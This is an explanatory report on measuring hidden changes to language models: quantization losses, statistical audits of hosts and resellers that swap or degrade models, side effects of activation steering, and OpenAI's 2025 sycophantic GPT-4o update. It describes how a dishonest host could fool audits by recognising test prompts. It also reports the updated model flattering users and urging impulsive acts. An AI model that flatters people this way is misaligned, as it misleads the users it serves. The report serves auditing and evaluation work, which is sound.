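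Results varied much more between models than the averages suggest. With the worst of the 4-bit methods, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a task that requires finding a hidden fact in a long text. Qwen-2.5 72B, which is almost the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same method on the same task. According to Mekala and colleagues, that method is the default for 4-bit quantization in two widely used software libraries. A company therefore can't rely on another model's results, even for a method that many people use.

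A drop can also be small because the original model already scored close to chance. On a task about whole novels, the original models scored around 30%, while guessing would score 25%, and quantization lowered their scores only slightly. Mekala and colleagues think the low starting score is the likely reason. The same problem would affect any benchmark that is too hard for the model.

The task of finding hidden facts came in 26 languages. The three 4-bit methods lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. The worst of them lowered scores by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8.4 in four less-used ones, such as Swahili and Tamil. The harm was greater outside English, but it didn't increase steadily as languages became rarer. In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) reached a different conclusion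 about another family of methods, which use a sample text, usually in English, to decide which weights need more precision. They tried sample texts in other languages and found no significant differences. They concluded that current practice does not disproportionately harm other languages, but a null result alone can't show that.

Quantized models have had little testing in many languages. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the earlier evaluations it reviews all used English benchmarks, although Bangla has well over 200 million speakers.

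Long reasoning gives rounding errors more chances to change the result. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found no loss in reasoning models with 8-bit weights and activations or with 4-bit weights alone, but significant risks at lower precision. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, also found that mild quantization did little harm, and examined the failures that occur below 4 bits. With one 3-bit method, a small reasoning model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average chain of reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of its 265 failures, the quantized model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 such failures for the original model.

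The probabilities changed most for words that start a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and least for mathematical symbols. Making these words less likely shortened the reasoning by 12–23% on average, usually without lowering accuracy. The 2025 study, however, found that quantized models did not write longer outputs. Differences in models and methods may explain the disagreement, since Lotfi and colleagues saw much smaller increases in larger models and with a different 3-bit method. Tests of quantized reasoning models should count tokens as well as right answers, because a quantized model that writes four times as much may cost more to run than the original.

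A model that uses software tools can also get worse with little change in its success rate. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models as customer-service agents that look up records and change settings over many steps. When Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, was quantized to 4-bit weights, its success rate on telephone-company tasks went from 66.7% to 65.4%, well within the noise. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The success rate hardly changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, and the model usually recovered. When the researchers counted a task as a success only if it had at most two failed calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

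Failed calls rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task tested, and in one of those two the rise was small, from 0.26% to 1.21%. With 8-bit weights, no combination showed a significant rise. The quantized Gemma model made almost no new kinds of mistake. It mostly made the same kinds of mistake as the original, about two and a half times as often. A company could therefore start with the kinds of error its original model already makes, which the benchmark's logs contain, and count them before and after quantization.

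## Tests of whether a hosted model's outputs have changed

The benchmark tests of quantized models compare two known versions and measure whether one is worse. People who use a model over the internet often don't know which version they are using. Many companies, known as hosts, run open models such as Meta's Llama for paying customers, and a host can quantize, watermark or replace a model without telling anyone. Customers can still test whether the outputs have changed. This takes far fewer samples than testing for quality, because every difference counts as evidence, even a harmless change of wording. For the same reason, finding a difference doesn't show that the answers got worse.

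### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose a customer asks the original model and the host's version to continue "The weather today is cold and" ten times each. The original writes "grey" eight times and "overcast" twice, while the host's version writes "grey" twice and "overcast" eight times. Both words are fine, so a grader would give the two versions the same score. But the outputs have probably changed, and a two-sample test measures how strong the evidence for a change is.

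Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test from the agreement between pairs of answers. The distance between two versions is

agreement within the original + agreement within the host's version − 2 × agreement between them

The original's ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 29 match, or 64.4%. The host's ten answers give the same figure. Of the 100 pairs that combine one answer from each version, 32 match. The distance is 0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32, or about 0.65. If the two versions had the same distribution, the distance would be zero on average.

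The software randomly splits the 20 answers into two groups of ten, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance of at least 0.65. About 2.3% of the splits do, so the p-value is 0.023.

Two long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which they have the same token. This makes the test efficient, but it can miss some changes. Suppose one version writes "hot days" and "cold nights", each half the time, and another writes "hot nights" and "cold days", each half the time. Both versions use the same words equally often at each position, so the distance between them is zero.

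The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions, using 250 answers per version (ten to each of 25 prompts, which were snippets of Wikipedia articles). By comparison, detecting a 0.2-point drop in accuracy can take 62,000 questions. An accuracy score loses most of the evidence of a change because questions the model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong, as happened with Llama's 8-bit cache.

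The test's power varied a lot between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it always detected 4-bit weights but detected 8-bit weights only 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

### Llama models from nine companies in 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (particular models offered by particular hosts), covering four Llama models and nine companies. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed, at a 1% significance level, from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights in at least five of ten repeated tests. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

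Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Fewer than one failure would be expected by chance alone. The results apply to those services in 2024 and are weak evidence about the same companies today.

They also don't show that customers got worse answers. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. But the published samples suggest that its output was mainly less random, which some customers might prefer. Asked to continue a truncated reference to a book, it named the same publisher and year in all three samples, while the original varied. On programming problems, the distance between two versions explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

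A watermark like Google's could also cause a model to fail this kind of test without lowering its average quality, because a fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt agree more often.

Passing is also weak evidence that a host hasn't changed a model. The host Together, which said it used quantization, passed every test. The paper discloses that one of its three authors co-founded Together. Hosts often return only text, so the audit had to compare characters instead of tokens, which lowered its statistical power.

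### Resold access to commercial models

Later audits examined resellers, which offer access to commercial models at a discount or in countries where the official service isn't available. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and tested eight models at three of them. They fingerprinted each endpoint by sending it chosen questions and finding the known model whose answers were most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model the customer had paid for. The model sold as GPT-5 at two services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

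Zhang and colleagues also tried their methods on six endpoints whose true models they knew. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the claimed model 3% of the time and missed a substituted model 5% of the time. For Gao and colleagues' test, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. False alarms can therefore explain perhaps one of the 11 mismatches.

But identifying the model isn't enough to tell how good its answers are. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%, so a customer asking such questions might not notice the substitution. On competition mathematics, they score 14.4% and 3.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% at each, compared with 83.8% through Google. Zhang and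 colleagues could not determine why.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made the check much cheaper. They ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and which ones they pick most differs from one model to the next. An audit repeats five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service.

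Each of the five questions gives a p-value, and the formula that combines them lets one very small value dominate. For example, four p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.001 combine to about 0.005. This helps the test detect a change when only one question distinguishes the two models.

Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, comparing each with itself and with the 15 others. For the four models whose costs they analysed, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Changing the settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same.

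### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

A text answer shows which token the software picked but not how close the alternatives were. Some hosts also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in return. Rounding noise makes the log-probabilities fluctuate, so the test averages each token's values over several requests. It then takes the average absolute difference between two periods and shuffles the requests between them to get a p-value.

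They compared this with two other methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks of one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | One token's log-probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
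| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest amount of fine-tuning in the benchmark. It probably works so well because most changes to a model affect all its weights, and therefore affect its answer to even a meaningless prompt.

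Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the log-probabilities moved by more than 1.0 on average (a factor of 2.7 in probability) and by far more than usual for that endpoint. The live monitoring was therefore much less sensitive than the benchmark result suggests, and may have missed many small changes. The team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. In at least one case, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the host converts tokens to text.

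Most hosts don't return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need them. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, rounding noise alone determines which one the model outputs, so the answer varies from run to run. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the answer stops varying.

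Low temperatures make a change to the model easier to detect when the top two tokens are tied. If the change shifts the gap between their scores by d, the signal-to-noise ratio of one answer at temperature T is d/(2T), which grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, the ratio shrinks to zero instead, because the model gives the same answer before and after the change.

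Random short prompts were enough to find such ties on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. With five tied prompts and three answers to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 on a similar benchmark. Hourly checks with this setup cost $2.20 a year. In the 2026 study, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days also found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one.

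### Moonshot's checks of Kimi hosts

A model's developer has a reliable original to compare with and knows which behaviour matters. Moonshot AI, which develops the open Kimi models, publishes a test for other companies that host them. The test replays a fixed set of conversations and compares each host's tool calls (the model's instructions to outside software) with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. It uses 4,000 requests, according to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*.

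Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls, a faster version of that service made 1,984, and the host Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format. If each service answered all 4,000 requests, the gap between 1,958 and 1,703 is 6.4 percentage points, more than five standard errors. Fireworks' version therefore probably behaved differently, but the counts don't show whether the calls it left out would have been useful.

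The check can also help find the cause of a problem. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer used it to investigate poor tool calling by Kimi K2 on vLLM, widely used software for running models. The model's weights were fine, and the solution was to update the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text the model reads.

A newer version has six tests. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong sampling settings had caused many of the poor scores users reported, so the first test checks whether a host enforces the right ones. Another runs the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 32 times, because long answers show cache bugs and quantization damage that short ones don't. This produces 960 answers per host, enough to detect a drop of about two points on those problems. Moonshot's own service scores 98.4%. The full set of tests takes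 about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is far more computing than sending the letter "x" takes, but a low score is direct evidence of worse answers.

### Fifty coding tasks a day

Outsiders can also track quality directly. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs Anthropic's coding tool on 50 programming tasks every day and reports the share it solves. The site also publishes the smallest measured change it would count as statistically significant. A true change of that size would be detected only about half the time, so the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 1.4 times as large.

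| Period | Tasks | Change needed for significance | Minimum detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 50 | 13.8 points | 20 points |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 points | 7 points |
| Month | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

These figures treat the tool's normal success rate as known exactly, so the real minimum is somewhat higher. A five-point fall that lasted three days would usually go unnoticed. Anyone who reacted to every significant daily result would get about 18 false alarms a year. But because the tracker runs the actual product, it can detect faults in the surrounding software and system prompt that a test of the model alone would miss.

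### What defeats outside checks

Nobody outside the company has the original weights of a closed model like Claude or GPT, so a tester can only compare today's outputs with earlier ones. The tester can't detect a change made before the first measurement. If the company doesn't announce its updates, the tester also can't tell whether an alarm came from a new model, new hardware or a fault.

A host can hide the information these tests rely on, deliberately or not. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach in 2025 returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosts. This made one-token checks there more expensive. A dishonest host could also recognise a prompt like "x", or a well-known benchmark question, and send only those requests to the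 genuine model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers another way a host could avoid detection: using the cheaper model for a random share of requests. If a host does this for one request in ten, the average difference is a tenth as large, and a tester needs about a hundred times as many samples. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share by finding the mixture of two known models that best fits the answers, but they tested this only in simulations where the share was the same for every question.

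More samples from one account don't help if the host always sends each user to the same version. If a tenth of users get a worse version, a tester with one account has a 90% chance of never seeing it. With 30 accounts assigned independently, the chance that none of them sees it falls to 4%. Uneven routing also happens by accident. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the worst point affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

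### An alarm inside the lab

A lab can run the same tests with fewer of these obstacles. It has the log-probabilities, the original weights and a record of every update. It can also test each server separately, so that averaging across servers doesn't hide a misconfigured one. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers add log-probability tracking to their internal tests.

The alarm is most useful for changes that should have no effect on the outputs, such as new hardware or faster software. If the outputs shift, engineers can look for a bug before anyone measures quality. A change that is expected to alter the outputs, such as quantization, will often set off the alarm even if it does no harm. The lab can then use the distances to find the prompts whose outputs changed most and give those answers to graders first. It still needs a random sample of ordinary requests to estimate the average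 loss, because the prompts with the largest changes aren't typical.

The threshold has to allow for how often the test runs. With hourly checks and a 1% false-positive rate, each server would produce about 88 false alarms a year. The lab can set a better threshold by comparing the unchanged model with itself across servers and busy periods. It can also require an alarm to persist before anyone responds.

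The lab also needs full-length answers to questions on the subjects its users ask about, collected with the product's filters and system prompt in place. A test that checks only the first token of the response to "x" would miss a new safety filter that blocks biology questions, and might miss an instruction to keep answers short.

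## Steering a model's internal activations and the side effects

Activation steering deliberately changes a model's internal activations, for example to make answers shorter or less biased, whereas quantization disturbs them as a by-product of saving memory. Engineers can adjust the strength of steering, so they can look for damage at a strength where it is obvious and then estimate how much remains at the strength they want to use. In October 2024, Anthropic reported a range of strengths in which steering Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to leave its general knowledge intact. Within that range, turning up a feature related to gender bias also raised the model's age bias score by 13%.

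### Adding a direction

The activation for each token is a long list of numbers, which every layer of the model updates. Steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering direction, a list of the same length, and α (alpha) is the strength. If h is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), v is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α is 2, then h′ is (2.0, 0.2, 2.1). Real activations have thousands of numbers. The later layers work with the altered list, so one addition can affect everything the model does afterwards. A negative α pushes the other way.

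One way to find v is to contrast two sets of prompts. To steer towards brevity, researchers run the model on prompts that elicit short answers and others that elicit long ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers use this difference of means to find "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits, starting only from a written description of the trait.

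The other way is to look for directions without deciding in advance what they should mean. In dictionary learning, a second, smaller network learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of millions. Anthropic compares an internal state made of features to a sentence made of words. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. The label therefore describes when the feature is active, which may differ from the effect of turning it up.

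No lab appears to have said that it steers the activations of a regular product for all its users. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a model with its internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, was online for 24 hours in 2024 as a research demo. The short-lived hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which may have used steering, was closer to a product feature. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that now concentrates on monitoring activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Monitoring, like a filter that reads activations, does not change them. The evidence on side effects therefore comes from laboratory tests, mostly of small open models.

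### 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure these side effects systematically. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which tests for nine kinds of social stereotype, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

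For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that band. Results on PubMedQA were similar. Anthropic called the band a "sweet spot" in which steering does not significantly affect capabilities, but this null result comes from a noisy test. The researchers estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, and they say the noise makes the curves fluctuate around zero and limits their ability to detect subtle effects. They do not report the smallest loss the test could detect, so a fall of half a percentage point inside the band may have gone unnoticed.

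A knowledge test can also miss a change that any reader would see. In *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six completions, some with "she" and some with "he". With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 5, the edge of the band, it gave one completion, with "she", and then explained why people often use that pronoun for nurses. At 12, it talked about women in elementary teaching. This is a single example, but the answer had already changed a good deal at 5, where the MMLU score looked fine.

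Steering often changed the targeted bias, though sometimes in an unexpected direction. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. On the political questions, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9. A feature for presenting multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine BBQ categories without lowering accuracy on that test.

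The age result alone would be weak evidence of a general problem. The 29 features and nine kinds of bias give 261 combinations, and about 13 of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Instructing a model can also have off-target effects. When Durmus and colleagues told the model which view to take on abortion, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%, depending on the view.

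### Side effects across 67 behaviours

A much larger study has since confirmed that off-target effects are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and refusing harmful requests, and found directions that reliably steered about 50 of them in each of three open models. They tested each direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, generating four answers per prompt at each strength. Another AI model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a line to measure how one score changed as they steered the other behaviour.

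After correction for the thousands of comparisons, between 33% and 50% of pairs showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, from negative to positive, so increasing steering from zero to its maximum would cause about half that change. The smallest effect the study could usually detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, and weaker side effects may be even more common. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the results. The scores themselves are less certain, because when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the AI's scores, their ratings agreed with the AI's well enough to meet the study's standard on only four.

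Most of the variation was in how elaborate or terse the answers were. Side effects were sometimes asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. Ong and colleagues found that a steering direction's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals, although a common safety check is to confirm that this similarity is low.

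They also tried to forecast side effects without steering the model. Their method correctly forecast whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the cases where it predicted the largest side effects. The simpler method of comparing directions was right for 66–75% of its own largest predictions, and the difference could be due to chance. A company could use such forecasts to choose which behaviours to test first, but it would still have to run the tests.

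Steering can also lower accuracy by far more than a few tenths of a point. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a feature-steering method called Auto Steer cut accuracy from 66% to 46% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 87% to 73% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Prompting kept accuracy at its original level but changed the target behaviour only modestly. The researchers note that they tested only one steering method, on one benchmark and one family of models.

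In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for getting two of Google's Gemma models to bring a given concept into their answers. An AI model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities. The table shows changes from the unsteered model for the smaller Gemma on English questions.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
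| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR, a steering method trained to imitate prompts | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Learned feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Adding an unrelated concept to an answer is bound to make it less relevant, so these losses may be larger than a company would see if it steered towards brevity. But prompting the model to include the same concept caused much smaller losses. Across 11 measures of side effects, no steering method produced more of the target concept than the prompt did without also doing more damage.

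Side effects tended to be worse in languages other than English. With difference of means, the loss of fluency averaged 0.58 across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, compared with 0.26 in English, while the gain in the target concept was the same. A company that tuned the steering strength only on English questions would miss this extra loss.

### Steering during training instead

Anthropic's work on persona vectors suggests a way to avoid some of the damage. Engineers can add the direction for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune the model, and remove it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* quotes Anthropic's comparison of this "preventative steering" to a vaccine.

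*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* compares steering during training with steering the finished model, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They then applied each method at the strength needed to bring hallucination back to its original level. Steering the finished model cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while steering during training left it at 79%. The researchers measured hallucination with only 20 questions, so the two methods were matched only roughly, but this is unlikely to explain a 42-point gap.

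The loss from preventative steering is still 14 points, or about 140 of the 1,000 facts. Preventative steering did not lower MMLU accuracy at any strength tested. A company that checked only MMLU would have concluded that the method did no harm, although the model had forgotten, or become unwilling to state, some of the facts the training was meant to teach it.

Preventative steering is also harder to adjust. An engineer can change the strength of ordinary steering, α, between requests, but changing the strength of preventative steering requires another training run. Because preventative steering is applied only during training, engineers can't remove a side effect from the deployed model by switching the steering off.

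### From high strengths to low ones

Toxicologists often give animals large doses of a chemical and use the results to estimate the harm from small ones. This method, dose-response testing, also suits steering because the steering strength α works as a dose. Suppose a company steers its model at strength 1. It tests the model on 10,000 benchmark questions, once without steering and once at strength 10, and finds that steering lowers accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. If 12% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the loss runs from 1.3 to 2.7 points.

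If the loss is proportional to the strength, it is 0.2 points at strength 1, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.27. Testing strength 1 directly on the same 10,000 questions would be much less precise. Even if only 4% of answers changed, the interval would be ±0.39 points, about twice the loss.

But the narrower interval depends on the assumption that the loss is proportional. These four curves all give a loss of 2.0 points at strength 10:

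| How the loss grows | Loss at 1 | Loss at 5 | Loss at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to strength | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| With the square of strength | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Only above a threshold of 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Quickly at first, then levelling off | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If the loss begins only above a threshold strength, the company might reject harmless steering. If the loss levels off as steering gets stronger, the estimate of 0.2 points is more than five times too low. This could happen if weak steering already removes a warning from every answer, leaving none for stronger steering to remove. A second test at strength 5 would probably show whether the loss levels off. But with 10,000 questions, the measured loss would be uncertain by about half a point, so the company could not reliably tell the first two curves apart.

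Anthropic's MMLU results look most like a threshold or an accelerating curve, so estimating the damage at strength 5 from a straight line between zero and strength 20 would exaggerate it. Ong and colleagues found that straight lines usually fitted well, with curvature that was "real but small". But they excluded strengths that made the text degenerate, and they fitted each line through both positive and negative strengths. A single line works for a behaviour that increases in one direction and decreases in the other. If accuracy falls in both directions, as it did in Claude 3 Sonnet, the two sides cancel and the line is flat. Tests for damage therefore need separate curves for positive and negative strengths.

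Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes even raised scores on tests unrelated to the target. When they reversed the steering direction on MMLU, the gains disappeared or became losses. One possible explanation is that a small push mainly changes answers that were nearly tied, which can raise or lower the score, while a large push disrupts answers to which the model gave a high probability.

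In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) gives a more extreme example, a single vector trained to steer a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Ordinary steering directions may not behave this way, but the example proves that an effect at high strength need not be a larger version of the effect at low strength.

Testing at high strength shows what might go wrong more reliably than it shows how often. At strength 12, for example, Claude answered a request about a nurse with remarks about schoolteachers. After seeing that, reviewers could count off-topic answers at the strength the company plans to use.

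## The GPT-4o update that users preferred and OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then its flagship chat model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Before the launch, the company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. More ratings might have revealed a small loss in Google's test of watermarked text, but in OpenAI's test users' reactions favoured the worse version, so more reactions would have made the company more confident in a bad decision.

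### Four reviews and a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff often test many small changes to a model's training separately and then combine them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

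An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, with 0.58 against 0.54. If they make up 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.58 against 0.56. Two changes that each shift 10% of the weight towards what users like could therefore pass separate tests but together make the flattering answer score higher.

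OpenAI reviewed the combined model in four ways. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. Safety evaluations mostly checked whether malicious users could get the model to do direct harm. A small A/B test compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and its results favoured the update. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and its published guidelines discouraged it, but no test in the launch process measured it.

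The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update on its testers' impressions alone. It chose to launch, and rolled the update out from Thursday to Friday. By Sunday, staff could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

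### Why more ratings would not have helped

OpenAI's account doesn't give the size of the A/B test, but a larger one would not have corrected the result. Suppose the thumbs-up share was 70% before the update, and that the update lowered it by 0.5 percentage points by making answers less useful but raised it by 1.5 points through flattery. The share then rises to 71%. This rise is 2.8 standard errors with 33,600 ratings per arm and 28 with 3.36 million, but the test would not reveal the half-point loss at any sample size. The update would also pass a non-inferiority test on the thumbs-up share.

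Measuring sycophancy directly would have taken very little data. If a reliable grader had found it in 5% of the old model's answers and 10% of the new model's (these figures are also invented), about 450 graded answers from each model would have been enough to detect the rise. OpenAI could have graded answers from the A/B test it was already running.

### What each metric records

The metrics that AI companies collect from users differ in what they record and how soon.

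| Metric | What it records | Who supplies it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs ratings | Whether someone liked or disliked one answer enough to click | The few users who rate | Usually within minutes |
| Side-by-side choices | Which of two answers to the same request someone prefers | Users who see both and choose | Usually within minutes |
| Usage | How often or how long people use the product | Everyone in the test | Hours to weeks |
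| Retention | Whether people come back | Everyone in the test | Days to months |

Users who rate answers may differ from those who don't. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says it is fairly obvious that people click thumbs-down in frustration, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. An outside rater has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but may not know what the user needed.

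Usage is an ambiguous measure of quality because people may send another message to explore a good answer or to correct a bad one. Retention takes longer to measure, but it covers people who never rate anything. However, people may also come back because a chatbot always takes their side.

All four are proxy metrics, measurements that stand in for something a company cares about but can't easily measure, such as the quality of advice. A guardrail metric is one that the company isn't trying to improve but doesn't allow to fall by more than a set amount, however much the proxy improves.

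An experiment at Meta shows why a proxy needs guardrails. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would receive a heart emoji, and used its predictions as a reward. They made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in whether this reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the chatbot with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the one with a weight of 0, and the one with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. But helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

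A company that looked only at hearts would have chosen the third version. Han and colleagues preferred the middle one as a compromise. They also found that too much weight on hearts could make the model end its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", and that the heart predictor sometimes penalised justified refusals.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, their predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the predictor to decide which models to release, but only together with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because hearts mainly capture a positive tone.

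### Experiments on flattery

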